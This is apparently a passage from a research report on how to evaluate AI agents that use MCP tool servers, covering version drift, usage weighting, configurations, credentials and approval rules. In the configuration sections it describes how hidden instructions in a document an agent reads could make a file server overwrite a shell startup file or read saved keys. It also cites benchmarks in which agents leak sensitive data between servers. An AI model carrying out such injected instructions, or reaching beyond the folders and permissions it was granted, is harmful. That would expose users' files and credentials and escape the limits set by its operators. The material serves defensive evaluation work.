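Liu and colleagues also tested how agents perform as tools change. Old versions often no longer ran, so the team had Claude Opus 4.5 modify 123 working servers, using the kinds of changes found in real version histories. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks on the original servers, then again after three rounds of changes and after five. Another language model scored how well they completed each task, from 1 to 10. The team also ran a smaller check with 50 real older versions and 86 tasks. The table gives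 the scores of the three strongest models.

| Model | Original servers | After five simulated rounds | Current real versions | Older real versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 7.56 | 6.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 7.33 | 6.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 7.40 | 7.10 |

After five rounds, GPT-5.4's score had fallen by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted city names and returned every train between the two cities. The new description mentioned that station codes were available from another tool, so the agent looked up one code per city and missed trains from the other stations.

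Liu and colleagues tested agents that had no memory of the original tools, so the results don't support the team's conclusion that agents struggle to adapt to changing tools. In the check with real versions, scores also fell when the team moved from current servers to older ones. The simplest explanation for both results is that the tasks suit the servers the team wrote them for. The team kept only tasks that looked clearly solvable with the original tools, so any other version, newer or older, puts the agent at a disadvantage.

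Under either interpretation, a score from one version of a server doesn't carry over to another. The experiment measured task completion, not harm, so it is unclear whether rates of unsafe behaviour change by a similar amount.

### What a repeatable test has to record

A version number alone doesn't fix a server's behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same calls to 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks, with the version of every server held fixed. Even so, 7 of the 59 tools changed their responses. Three of them changed after the team reinstalled the same version. One way this can happen is that the installer fetches a newer release of some library the server depends on. A tool can also respond differently because an outside service or its data have changed. With only 16 servers, the study can't say how common this is across a registry, but it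 shows that an evaluator needs a fuller record:

- **The date and the full list of servers from which the sample came.** The registry's interface returns only its current state, as *mcp registry census* notes, so an evaluator who didn't save the August list can't download it in December. Afsar's published seed can reproduce the draw only if the list has survived.
- **The exact software.** This means the server's version, the versions of its libraries, and a copy of the package in case the author deletes it. For a remote server, the evaluator can record only the address and whatever version the server reports.
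- **The protocol version and the complete reply to `tools/list`.** The reply preserves the tool definitions that the model saw. The Agentic AI Foundation gives similar advice to companies that run MCP tools: track a version for each tool and the specification it supports.
- **Every call and its response.** The evaluator also needs the starting contents of any files, databases or accounts that the tools can change.

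A later researcher can check whether a server still behaves as it did by repeating the recorded calls and comparing the new responses with the recorded ones, after removing details such as timestamps that differ every time. This detects only changes that affect the responses to those calls. In an experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, two altered tools passed every check because none of the stored calls triggered the altered behaviour. A tool that had started sending copies of the user's data elsewhere would also pass if its responses stayed the same.

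An evaluator can freeze the servers so that every model gets the same tools. For local servers, the evaluator keeps the software and its libraries in a fixed image and restores the same files before each run. Remote servers can be replaced with stored responses, as the older benchmark StableToolBench does for web services.

Replaying recorded responses works well for a tool that looks up a fact, although an agent may make a call that nobody recorded. Replay works badly for tools that take actions. If an agent deletes a message and then lists the mailbox, the recorded response will still include the message. The agent may reasonably try to delete it again, and the evaluator could mistake this for reckless behaviour. A safety test of action tools therefore needs a working substitute for the system the tools change, such as the mailbox, which takes much more effort to build than a file of responses.

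Freezing also affects which servers are tested. Liu and colleagues bundled their 123 servers into one package so that others could repeat the benchmark, and left out servers that needed a key for an outside service. They acknowledge that companies often maintain such servers and update them more frequently. An agent could also use these servers to reach a real mailbox or payment account, so a frozen set can easily lack the highest-stakes tools.

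Servers frozen in a test set keep their old flaws. A test set from 2025 could contain the version of Anthropic's Git server whose `git_add` tool let callers read files outside the project, a flaw the company has since fixed. Some users may still run that version, depending on how their configuration files specify the server, but a new user would get the repaired one. A frozen set is better for comparing two models, because any difference in results then comes from the models and chance. To estimate how agents behave with current servers, an evaluator has to draw a new sample. Running one model on both sets in the same week would show how much the results differ between frozen and current servers.

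## Published servers compared with the servers people use

Even a fresh random sample from a registry counts every server equally. To describe agents in use, researchers have to weight servers by popularity, and their choice of popularity measure can triple a result.

### Published, starred, downloaded, configured, called

Suppose a developer publishes the weather server. Someone who likes the idea stars the repository, and someone else's computer downloads the package. A user adds the server to a configuration file, and the host starts it. Finally, a person asks about rain and the model calls `get_weather`. Researchers have treated each of these events as a sign of use, but any of them can happen without the next. Users can also configure and call a remote server without downloading anything.

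Playwright, Microsoft's server for controlling a web browser, shows how much a server's presence in configurations can differ from its use. It has many stars, and GitHub's cloud agent, which works on programming tasks that developers assign to it, can start it without anyone asking for a browser. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a session log in which the agent starts GitHub's own MCP server and Playwright before it looks at the code. But browser use is a tiny part of the agent's work. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) sorts 28.5 million of its tool calls, and browser interaction falls within a remainder of about 2.6% that also includes planning, memory and delegation to other agents. Because a survey of configurations would count Playwright in every session that starts this way, it would make browser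 use look much more common than a survey of calls would.

### How the weight changes the answer

A usage weight is a number, such as downloads, that makes a widely used server count for more in an average. If $x_i$ is the result for item $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the weighted average is

$$\bar{x}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

To find the share of action tools, set $x_i$ to 1 for an action tool and 0 for any other. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the plain share of published tools. Stein also weighted each tool by its server's downloads from npm and PyPI, with very different results:

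| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share weighted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose tools | 14.3% | 45.4% |
| Software and IT tools | 67% | 94% |

Most published tools only read or analyse, but tools that change something account for most downloads. General-purpose tools, such as browsers and command lines, make up more than three times as large a share of downloads as of published tools.

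Part of the difference arises because the two columns cover different tools. The first covers all 177,436, while the second covers only the 42,498 whose servers Stein could match to download records. Even before weighting, 64% of the matched servers have at least one action tool, compared with 58% of servers in the full collection. That gap is small next to the increase from 36.0% to 64.8%, so the weights probably explain most of it. The unweighted share of action tools among the 42,498 matched tools would show how much of the increase comes from the weights.

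Stein also reports that action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The 65% is the share at the end of that period, whereas the 64.8% in the table pools all 16 months. The two can be nearly equal because downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so the early months hardly affect the pooled figure. The near match also implies that the share was already around 65% in the months with the most downloads, so most of the rise must have come early, when there were few downloads. Anthropic released the protocol on 25 November 2024, so the 27% covers less than a week of public use and is a weak baseline for a trend.

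The rise in general-purpose tools was smaller but steadier, from 41% to 50% of downloads. Over the same period, general-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of those published. A registry survey that didn't weight servers by downloads would therefore have missed the shift towards browsers and command lines.

### A few servers carry most of the weight

Most public MCP projects attract hardly any attention. For *MCP in Practice*, Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues (2025) collected 2,874 servers from the marketplace PulseMCP and looked up their GitHub stars. The top ten servers held 45.7% of the stars, and the top 10% held 88.3%. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) found 131,727 active MCP-related repositories containing code, but only a quarter had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits (saved changes).

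Star counts exaggerate the importance of some servers because people star whole repositories. A 2025 O'Reilly article on the PulseMCP data lists MindsDB among the top ten. MindsDB was an established database product years before MCP existed, so many of its stars probably have nothing to do with its server. The analysis also left out repositories that hold several servers, which would exclude the protocol's own collection of reference servers, including the filesystem server.

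Downloads are concentrated too. Stein classed servers as official if a registered company publishes them. These servers received 45 million of the 78 million downloads but supply less than 5% of the tools. On npm, the 13 most downloaded servers (the top 1%) account for 79.3% of downloads, and on PyPI the top 13 account for 42.9%.

With weights this uneven, a large sample can contain surprisingly little information. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give an equally precise average:

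$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Imagine that an evaluator tests an agent on 100 servers. Ten of them share 45.7% of the weight equally, and the other 90 share the remaining 54.3% equally. If the weights add up to 1, each of the ten has a weight of 0.0457 and each of the others about 0.0060, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{10 \times 0.0457^2 + 90 \times 0.00603^2} \approx 41$$

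The evaluator runs 100 tests but gets the precision of about 41. For a failure rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from about ±10 percentage points to about ±15. This formula assumes that the results don't depend on the weights. If they do, weighting can also change the average substantially. For example, an agent that failed on all ten popular servers and on none of the others would have a failure rate of 10% without weights and 45.7% with them.

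Real download weights are much more uneven than in this example. Even if the 13 leading npm servers shared their 79.3% equally, the effective sample size could not exceed

$$\frac{13}{0.793^2} \approx 21$$

no matter how many other servers were in the data. The same calculation for PyPI gives a limit of about 71. A download-weighted result for npm therefore depends mainly on a handful of products, and one wrong label can change it noticeably. Stein acknowledges this risk. It is greatest for the general-purpose share, because human raters often disagreed with that label.

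Weighting a random sample afterward doesn't solve the problem. If 13 servers are 1% of the npm data, there are about 1,300 in total, and a random sample of 100 would include one of the 13 on average. About a third of such samples would include none, and weighting can't account for servers that weren't tested. It would be better to test all 13, draw a random sample from the rest, and weight the two groups by their shares of downloads.

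### Stars say little about security

A server's star count, which some users take as a sign of safety, had almost no relationship with its number of scanner findings in Kraishan's census of the official registry. The rank correlation was 0.008, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Part of the reason is again that popular projects are bigger, so Kraishan fitted a statistical model that compares servers of similar size, age and upkeep. Each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of a server's stars (plus one) multiplied the odds of a high-severity finding by 0.78. For a server with 1,000 stars compared with one that has none, that works out as

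$$0.78^{\ln 1001} \approx 0.18$$

or roughly a fifth of the odds. This is a sizeable advantage, but code size can cancel it: in the same model, a popular server with about 13 times as many files would be back where it started. The model also explained very little of the variation between servers, so a user can't tell much about a particular server from its stars, age and size together.

Kraishan also ranked the servers by stars and divided them into ten equal groups. The scanner reported a high-severity weakness in 7.5% of the most popular group and 18.6% of the second least popular. But 7,156 of the servers, about half, have no stars, so every server in the second-lowest group and the groups on either side of it has zero stars, and the order among them is arbitrary. The 18.6% therefore has nothing to do with popularity, and Kraishan's suggested explanation, that these servers may have enough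 visibility to attract users but too little to attract reviewers, can't be right. A fairer comparison is between the top group's 7.5% and the 11.1% for all scanned servers. Both figures come from raw scanner reports, which include false alarms.

An evaluator can't assume that popular servers lack the weaknesses found in a random sample of servers. A flaw in a popular server also affects more people.

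### What a download counts

Downloads indicate use more directly than stars do, because a download means a computer has at least fetched the program. But Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download records. The other 80% can't be weighted by downloads, though they may still have users.

The number of downloads also depends on how people run a server. An automated build that starts from an empty machine every night may download the weather package 30 times a month. Someone who asks about the weather every day on one laptop may download it once, because `npx` keeps a copy. A company that stores packages on an internal mirror may add one download for a thousand employees. Stein's location figures have a similar weakness. About half of PyPI downloads come from internet addresses in the United States, but a download by an automated build in an American data centre counts as American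 wherever the build's owner lives.

Download counts from npm and PyPI omit hosted services, because a user who switches on a ready-made connector in a chat application downloads nothing from either one. This gap is probably growing, since remote-only servers overtook installable packages between Afsar's two counts of the official registry. The download counts also omit private tools and tools built into the host. Stein warns that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what runs in routine production.

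Download records also don't show which tools an agent used. Stein treats each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose the weather server has one tool, a browser server has 20 action tools, and each server has 1,000 downloads. Action tools then account for 20,000 of the 21,000 counted uses, or 95%, even though half the downloads were of a server that only reads data. In the published results, servers mainly for software and IT make up 90% of server downloads, but software and IT tools make up 94% when each download counts once per tool.

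To check the download data, Stein compared it with use counts from Smithery, which include servers that Smithery's users reach remotely. According to the main text, IT tools make up 80% of uses on Smithery and 90% of downloads, so downloads lean slightly towards developers. However, an appendix table puts the Smithery figure at 65% by server and 75% by tool, which would make the lean more than slight. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The Smithery counts also cover only January to August 2025, while the downloads run to February 2026.

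In the same table, scientific and technical research accounts for 23% of server uses on Smithery but only 3% of server downloads. When each use of a server is counted as a use of all its tools, its share of uses falls to 6%. A few heavily used servers with very few tools would produce this pattern.

Use counts cover remote servers, but outside researchers often can't see what tools those servers offer. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, sampled 150 Smithery servers at three levels of use. Only 56 were reachable, and 53 of those required a login to list their tools.

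### Records of actual tool calls

Since 2025, AI companies and researchers have published records of the calls agents make. The largest record is from Microsoft. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026, covering 3.2 million users, 761 million model calls and almost as many tool runs. But Microsoft released only totals, so outsiders can't count the calls to any particular server.

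Three other records break down the calls by tool. Richards and colleagues collected logs of GitHub's cloud agent, including failed sessions, from 40,565 public repositories with at least ten stars. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from developers who chose to record their sessions publicly, most of them with Anthropic's Claude Code. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) has a small log from a workshop where curators of biological databases used Claude Code. A fourth record, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), sorts calls made through the company's public API by field of work instead of by tool.

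| Record | Period | Tool calls | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | May 2025 to September 2026 | 28.5 million | files 39.9%, shell 37.4% |
| Baumann and colleagues | February to September 2026 | 2 million | shell over 45% |
| *Agents for Everyone* | one workshop | 5,816 | shell 47%, files 27%, one specialist MCP server 13% |
| Anthropic | late 2025 to early 2026 | 998,481 sampled | software engineering nearly 50% |

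In all three records with a breakdown by tool, most of the agents' calls are for files and the shell, and coding agents normally have built-in tools for both. In the largest of the three, GitHub operations make up 3.8% of calls, and code review and scanning make up 2.1%. Even if all of these and the 2.6% remainder went through MCP servers, they would total 8.5% of calls. That total excludes set-up and progress steps, which make up another 14.2% and include starting the servers. The servers in a registry therefore probably account for a small share of this agent's calls.

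The workshop log is an exception. Its specialist server, which looks up terms in ontologies (the standard vocabularies biologists use to label data), received about 750 calls. A single set of usage weights for everyone would give a server like this almost no weight, even though it was as important to these users as reading files.

None of these records confirms or refutes Stein's estimate that about 65% of use involves action tools. Richards and colleagues put viewing and editing files in one category. A shell tool has the same name whether its command lists a folder or deletes it. Researchers would have to classify the commands themselves to separate reading from acting, which the two large public collections of logs make possible.

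Anthropic's record comes closer to measuring consequences. A model rated each call in context and classified only 0.8% of the sample, about 8,000 calls, as irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Some of these may have been tests, because Anthropic can't always tell a simulated action from a real one. The low percentage is consistent with the high share of action tools, because a programmer can usually undo a file edit. The model also classified 80% of calls as coming from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Anthropic considers this an upper limit, since the model often identified human involvement where there was none.

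Software engineering's share of these calls, nearly 50%, is well below the 90% that Stein found for downloads. Stein's category also includes running computer systems, and Anthropic analysed its own coding product separately, but the gap still suggests that npm and PyPI over-represent programmers. Anthropic notes that its sample favours long tasks, because a programming task with 100 calls counts 100 times as much as a request that needs one. Software engineering's share of tasks could therefore be even lower.

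The choice between counting calls and counting tasks matters a great deal for safety. In *APEX-Harm* (2026), a safety test set in simulated workplaces, an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.8 had eight MCP servers available. These were attack tests, not ordinary work, but they show how unevenly an agent can use servers that someone has configured together. Three of the eight were:

| Server | Share of 8,700 calls | Runs with at least one call, of 180 |
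|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 87.6% | 177 |
| Mail | 0.8% | 21 |
| Calendar | 0.1% | 4 |

Download counts would weight all eight servers equally, since setting up the agent installs each of them once. Call counts would give the mail server almost no weight, even though the agent used it in 12% of runs and a single message can leak a confidential file. For harms that need only one call, the share of tasks in which an agent uses a server is a better weight. None of the large records includes that share for individual public servers, but GitHub, Anthropic and Smithery could probably calculate it from logs they already have.

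## What a real agent configuration contains beyond a listed server

Even perfect usage weights would describe only individual servers. Two people who install the same file server from the same listing can end up with agents of very different power because the rest of their configurations differ.

### The parts of a configuration

The table below takes a configuration apart. The operator is the person or company that sets up the agent.

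| Part | Example | What a registry entry shows |
|---|---|---|
| Servers installed together | A file server and a mail server | Each server on its own |
| Launch settings | The folder that the file server may open | At most, that the setting exists |
| Credentials | A database account that can delete tables | At most, that the server needs a password |
| Version | One fixed release, or whatever is newest | The published versions, but not the user's |
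| Built-in tools | A shell, a file editor | Nothing |
| Operator's instructions | "Run the tests before each commit" | Nothing |
| Approval rules | Ask before writing, but not before reading | Nothing |

No single file holds the whole configuration. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight ways to configure coding agents from inside a project, based on the documentation of five agents. Claude Code reads its servers from `.mcp.json` and its hooks (scripts that the host runs at set points in a session) from `.claude/settings.json`. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a TOML file, which a program written to read JSON will skip. For GitHub Copilot, developers enter the servers on GitHub's website, so the servers don't appear in the repository.

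The operator's instructions are usually in a text file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the host adds to the model's context in every session. A line such as "never push to the main branch" makes a push less likely, but the model can still make the call unless a rule in the host's settings blocks it. An evaluator who copies the servers but leaves out the instructions may therefore see the model use the same tools differently.

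### One file server, four configurations

The configuration file at the start of this report gives the filesystem server one folder, the user's desktop. In Claude Code, a second file could hold these approval rules:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["mcp__filesystem__read_text_file"],
    "ask": ["mcp__filesystem__write_file"]
  }
}
```

The model can then read any text file in the folder without approval, but the user has to approve each `write_file` call. The server's other writing tools would need the same rule. Moving the second entry to the `allow` list removes the approval requirement for `write_file`.

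Suppose an attacker has hidden instructions in a document that the agent reads. The harm they could do with this one server depends on the folder and the approval rule:

| Folder given at launch | Approval for writing | What the hidden instructions could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Every time | Read files on the desktop; change one only if the user agrees |
| Desktop | Never | Also overwrite anything on the desktop |
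| Home folder | Every time | Read saved keys and passwords; change a file only if the user agrees |
| Home folder | Never | Also add a command to the file that the user's terminal runs when it opens |

In the last row, a server that has no tool for running commands can be used to run them. The listing, the package and the tool definitions are the same in all four rows, so any survey of published servers would rate all four the same. The third row also depends on the rest of the configuration, because an attacker who gets the agent to read a private key still needs another tool to send it out.

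The folder setting restricts only this server. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in manual mode asks before it edits files or runs most commands, but it runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, including `cat`, which prints a file. Unless another rule or a sandbox prevents it, the model could use `cat` to read a file outside the folder the user gave the file server. An evaluator who tested the server alone would overestimate how much the folder setting protects this user.

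The data an agent can reach also matters. *MCPHunt* (2026) tests whether agents carry sensitive data from one server to another where it doesn't belong. The agent had eight servers, including a file server confined to its workspace and a shell limited to 36 commands. With GPT-5.4, between 19.0% and 26.7% of runs in the three risky environments had an unsafe data flow. In harmless environments with the same list of servers, the rate was 0% for every model. One difference was that the risky environments had credentials in their project history. To reproduce a failure rate, an evaluator would need a record of the files and accounts as well as the configuration.

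### Credentials and versions

A server's credential determines what it can do in someone's account, and most servers seem to need one. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025), a study of more than 5,000 open-source servers by the security company Astrix, found that about 88% require credentials. Over half rely on long-lived static keys or access tokens.

That seems at first to conflict with Afsar's random draw, in which nearly half of the servers started without credentials and only 13.3% stopped for lack of them. The draw covered only local npm packages, which probably explains part of the difference. Many servers can also start and list their tools without a key, and fail only when the model calls a tool. Some of the servers that passed Afsar's test may therefore have been unable to do any useful work.

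Leaked credentials give a rough picture of what people connect. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked. Popular setup guides are partly to blame, because they often tell readers to paste keys straight into the file. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) breaks down the working ones:

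- Google keys: 19.2%
- connection strings for PostgreSQL databases: 14%
- keys for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, which fetch or search the web: 34.1% together

A PostgreSQL connection string normally contains a database's address, an account name and a password. About 300 of the working secrets were of this type, but the count doesn't separate out read-only accounts. The sample also misses people who sign in through a browser, since that method doesn't have to leave a key in the file.

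The version can be just as important, because the tools in an unpinned server may change with the next release. The launch command shown earlier names the package `@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem` but no version, so a fresh installation gets the newest release. Adding an @ sign and a version number would pin the version. Ishchin writes in *We scanned 900 MCP configs on GitHub. 75% had security problems* that "nobody pins versions". That is probably an exaggeration, but if it is even roughly right, an evaluator can't tell from most public configuration files which version is in use.

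### Approval rules in the host

Majeed and colleagues studied 1,723 open-source host applications and found that 85.2% keep their server list in a file. Only 37.2% require approval before a tool runs, but 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off. AstrBot, for example, has a switch for each server on its dashboard and runs an active server's tools without asking the user again. The application 5ire does ask for approval, and the user can answer "always", "never" or "only this once".

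One application in five has neither control. In these, the model's request is enough to run any tool on any connected server.

These are percentages of applications, not users, so a hobby project with ten GitHub stars counts as much as a product with a million users. The sample excludes closed-source hosts such as Claude Desktop. More than a fifth of the applications are tools for building or testing MCP software, whose users may have little need for an approval step. The study examined source code, which shows whether a control exists but not how people set it. For example, a 5ire user who answers "always" to every approval request has no more protection from approvals than a user of an application without them.

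Permission files record some users' choices about what an agent may do. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a shell command, but the user can tell it not to ask again. According to Claude Code's documentation, that choice is permanent for that command in that project, while the same choice for file edits lasts only until the session ends. Shell permissions therefore accumulate as people work, and an agent may have far more freedom after a month than on the first day.

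The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these files from public GitHub repositories and counted the commands that Claude Code could run without asking:

| Command | What it does | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | searches for files, and can run another command on each result | 29.0% |
| `rm` | deletes files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | downloads from or uploads to any web address | 21.3% |
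| `git push` | publishes code changes | 19.7% |
| `python` | runs any Python program | 14.5% |

Only 1.1% of the files had a rule forbidding anything. Even a ban on `curl` would do little if `python` is allowed, because a few lines of Python can also upload a file.

Developers normally keep this settings file out of their repositories. The people who published theirs may be less careful than average, or may have had nothing sensitive in the project. UpGuard also counts each file as one user, although one person can have a file for every project. The percentages are good evidence that broad permissions are common, but poor estimates of the rates among all Claude Code users.

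In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some software practitioners said they gave blanket approval but kept certain tools, commands, credentials or sensitive code off limits. UpGuard hardly ever found rules that forbid things, though one would expect such people to write them. They may set limits in other ways, such as never giving the agent a credential. The interviewees also looked more closely at requests that were risky, unexpected or made in an unfamiliar setting. A simulated user who approves every call, or refuses a fixed share of them, would not reproduce this behavior.

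A rule that calls for review no longer guarantees that a person sees the request. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic has a second model review actions in the user's place, though the user's own "ask" and "deny" rules still apply. An evaluator copying such a configuration therefore needs the mode as well as the rules.

### Why rates for single servers don't give rates for combinations

We can't work out how often agents have a dangerous pair of tools from the rate of each tool alone. Suppose 20% of configurations include a server that reads private data and 10% include one that sends messages. The share with both could be anywhere from 0%, if the two groups don't overlap, to 10%, if every configuration with a message server also has a private-data server. Multiplying the rates gives 2%, which is right only if the two are independent, meaning that configurations with one are no more or less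 likely to have the other.

In general, if a share $a$ of configurations has property A and a share $b$ has property B, the share with both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(a,b)$$

Independence is a poor assumption here. A company that connects its agent to a mailbox may well connect it to the company's documents for the same job, which raises the true figure. Someone whose host already has a browser has less reason to install a browser server, which lowers it.

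UpGuard warns about what permissions allow when chained together, but its separate percentages can't establish how many developers have granted the whole chain. To publish altered code without any review, an agent needs permission to run `git add` (in 32.6% of files), `git commit` (24.5%) and `git push` (19.7%). If these permissions were independent, about 1.6% of files would contain all three, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 19.7%. It is probably much nearer 19.7%, because the commands are consecutive steps in the same job, and a developer tired of approving one is likely to be tired of approving the others.

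For the host applications, the combined rate can be worked out. Since 20.0% have neither an on/off control nor an approval step, about 80% have at least one, and the share with both is

$$77.2\% + 37.2\% - 80.0\% \approx 34\%$$

Multiplying the two shares would have given 29%. The two controls occur together more often than chance would predict, and more than nine in ten of the applications that ask for approval also have switches. This calculation also needed the share of applications with neither control, which can only come from checking for both controls in the same application.

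Even separate percentages can reveal overlap when both are high. In Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026), a survey of senior technical staff at large companies, 62% of respondents at software companies were trying to connect agents to documentation systems and 53% to cloud infrastructure, so at least 15% must have been trying to connect both. An agent with both connections could, if badly configured, read hidden instructions in a shared document and then change the machines that run a company's product. But these figures describe whole companies, which may keep the two connections in separate agents.

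There is a similar problem one step earlier, because a share of servers is not a share of configurations. Suppose every configuration has five servers and 10% of all installed servers can run commands. If those servers are spread out as evenly as possible, half of the configurations contain one. If they are bunched together, with five in the same configuration each time, only 10% do. With independent choices the share would be

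$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

A registry can't supply even the starting figure of 10%, since the servers that people install differ from those that developers publish.

Five is a plausible number of servers. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* reports a survey of nearly 100 technical people, run by the software company Zuplo in November and December 2025, in which most MCP users had between two and seven servers configured. Majeed and colleagues cite a survey by Guo and colleagues which found that 80.9% of client applications connect to a single server, but that figure counts applications, including ones with hardly any users, while Zuplo asked people. Both results can be true if most people use the minority of applications that accept several servers.

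### Configurations in public repositories

Researchers need whole configurations to measure combinations directly. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best starting point so far, a dataset that links servers to the public projects that configure them. The paper searched public code for signs that a project uses MCP and found 16,165 candidate repositories. It then requested twelve fixed file paths, such as `.mcp.json` and `.cursor/mcp.json`, from each repository and read the list of servers in every file it found.

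This produced 9,200 declarations, each an entry for one server in one file. The team matched 5,975 of them (65%) to a known server by package, address or name. Some projects declare the same server in several files, so the matches cover 5,138 distinct repository-server pairs.

The count of 16,165 includes projects that only contain code for connecting to servers, so it is not a count of configured agents. Tounoussi and colleagues have not measured how often a match is correct, and they warn that one of their rules can link a stray argument to the wrong server. Names are also a weak basis for matching. In about 18,000 Claude Code settings files, UpGuard (2026) found many server names that differed only in capital letters or separators, and some misspellings.

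The dataset keeps each server's launch command and arguments, so a researcher could check which folders people let the filesystem server access and whether they pin its version. The paper doesn't report which servers appear together or how many are pinned to a version, but it lists both as questions for future research.

Anyone who counts combinations in this dataset should group the declarations by file. Two files in one repository may belong to different hosts, so grouping by repository would pair servers that no agent ever had together. The unmatched declarations are a bigger problem. If each declaration had a 65% chance of a match, independently of the others, the chance of identifying both servers in a pair would be

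$$0.65^2 \approx 42\%$$

For three servers, it would be about 27%. Private servers are probably over-represented among the missing ones, because there is no catalogue to match them against.

The main bias is that developers chose to commit these files in public. Developers have good reason not to commit a file that contains a password, so many of the configurations with access to real accounts are missing. Personal settings usually stay in the user's home folder, and company projects are mostly in private repositories. Some of the public files will be examples for readers to copy. The twelve paths lead only to JSON files, so they miss Codex's TOML files and the servers that Copilot users enter on GitHub's website. Of the host applications that Majeed and colleagues studied, 14.8% store their server configurations only in a database, so there is no file to collect.

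Few established projects commit such files. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) covers active open-source projects that were at least 18 months old and had at least 352 commits. In March 2026, 4,738 of these had files that configure a coding agent. Of those, 4,463 had instruction files, but only 124 (2.6%) had an MCP configuration. The share of developers who use MCP may be higher, since some may keep their servers in personal settings. Still, the low count suggests that most of the declarations in MCP-Eco come from newer or smaller projects, whose configurations may differ from those of professional teams.

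Ishchin's scan of more than 900 public configurations has the same bias. The most popular server in it was a bare wrapper around a shell. If that also holds for private configurations, a sample of published servers greatly understates how many agents can run any command. But the wrapper could also rank first because many people copied one tutorial.

### What registries leave out

The largest gap in public registries may be the servers that companies build for themselves. For *Building MCP servers in the real world*, Orosz and Nilsson (2025) collected answers from 46 software engineers and interviewed Jeremiah Lowin, who created FastMCP, a popular Python kit for writing servers. Lowin estimated that perhaps ten public servers are heavily used, that the many others have almost no users, and that far more use happens inside companies. He described the median MCP user as someone who uses an internal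 server to reach their employer's data warehouse, the central database for its business records.

Lowin, who runs Prefect, says almost every team the company now talks to serves people inside its own organisation. His impression may reflect Prefect's customers more than MCP users in general. The survey responses provide weaker support for the same pattern. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *MCP Research Report*, about a third of the 46 respondents mentioned building or using internal servers, but they volunteered, so this share is only a rough guide. One respondent uses only internal servers, including the company's own versions for GitHub and Jira, because the company tailors those connections so heavily.

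Stacklok's December 2025 survey of 300 technical leaders is larger but less direct. A third of the companies host, or plan to host, their MCP servers entirely or mostly on their own premises or in a private cloud. But a company can run a public server on its own machines, so a server's location doesn't show who wrote it. The survey also found that 59% were building, or planned to build, their MCP platform in-house with open-source software, but that platform could be a system for managing other people's servers. Neither figure measures the share of agents with a private server, and both are a year old.

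The gap matters for safety tests because an internal server may give an agent access to customer records or unreleased products, with an employee's permissions.

A ready-made connector is typically a remote server that the maker of a chat application offers to its users, who switch it on and sign in. The server may well be in a registry, but the registry doesn't show who has switched it on, with which account, or alongside which other connectors. That information is usually in the user's account with the application's maker, so a scan of public files misses it too.

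The best-documented tools missing from server registries are those that come with the host. A coding agent may have a shell before its user adds any server, and the shell lets it use every command-line program on the machine. In nearly a fifth of UpGuard's files, a `git push` permission let the agent publish code to a remote repository without asking, using an installed program and whatever login the developer had saved. A survey of MCP servers would classify the same agent as unable to access GitHub unless it also had a GitHub server. It would also miss a cloud provider's command-line program, which can delete a company's machines if the developer is logged in.

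This also affects tests of a single server. If a registry server's only dangerous tool deletes files, adding the server to a coding agent with an unrestricted shell gives the agent almost no new power, but adding it to a chat application without a shell gives the application a new ability to delete files. The risk a server adds therefore depends on the host, and an evaluator who puts every sampled server into the same bare test program measures that risk for only one kind of user.

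Skill files are harder to classify. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent can load for a particular job. Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found 2,430 skills and 138 MCP configuration files, but one MCP file can list many servers, so comparing projects is fairer. Of the 2,525 projects with Claude Code files, 17.1% had at least one skill and 4.2% had an MCP configuration. The bias towards committed files probably inflates this difference, because skills rarely need passwords and are easy to share.

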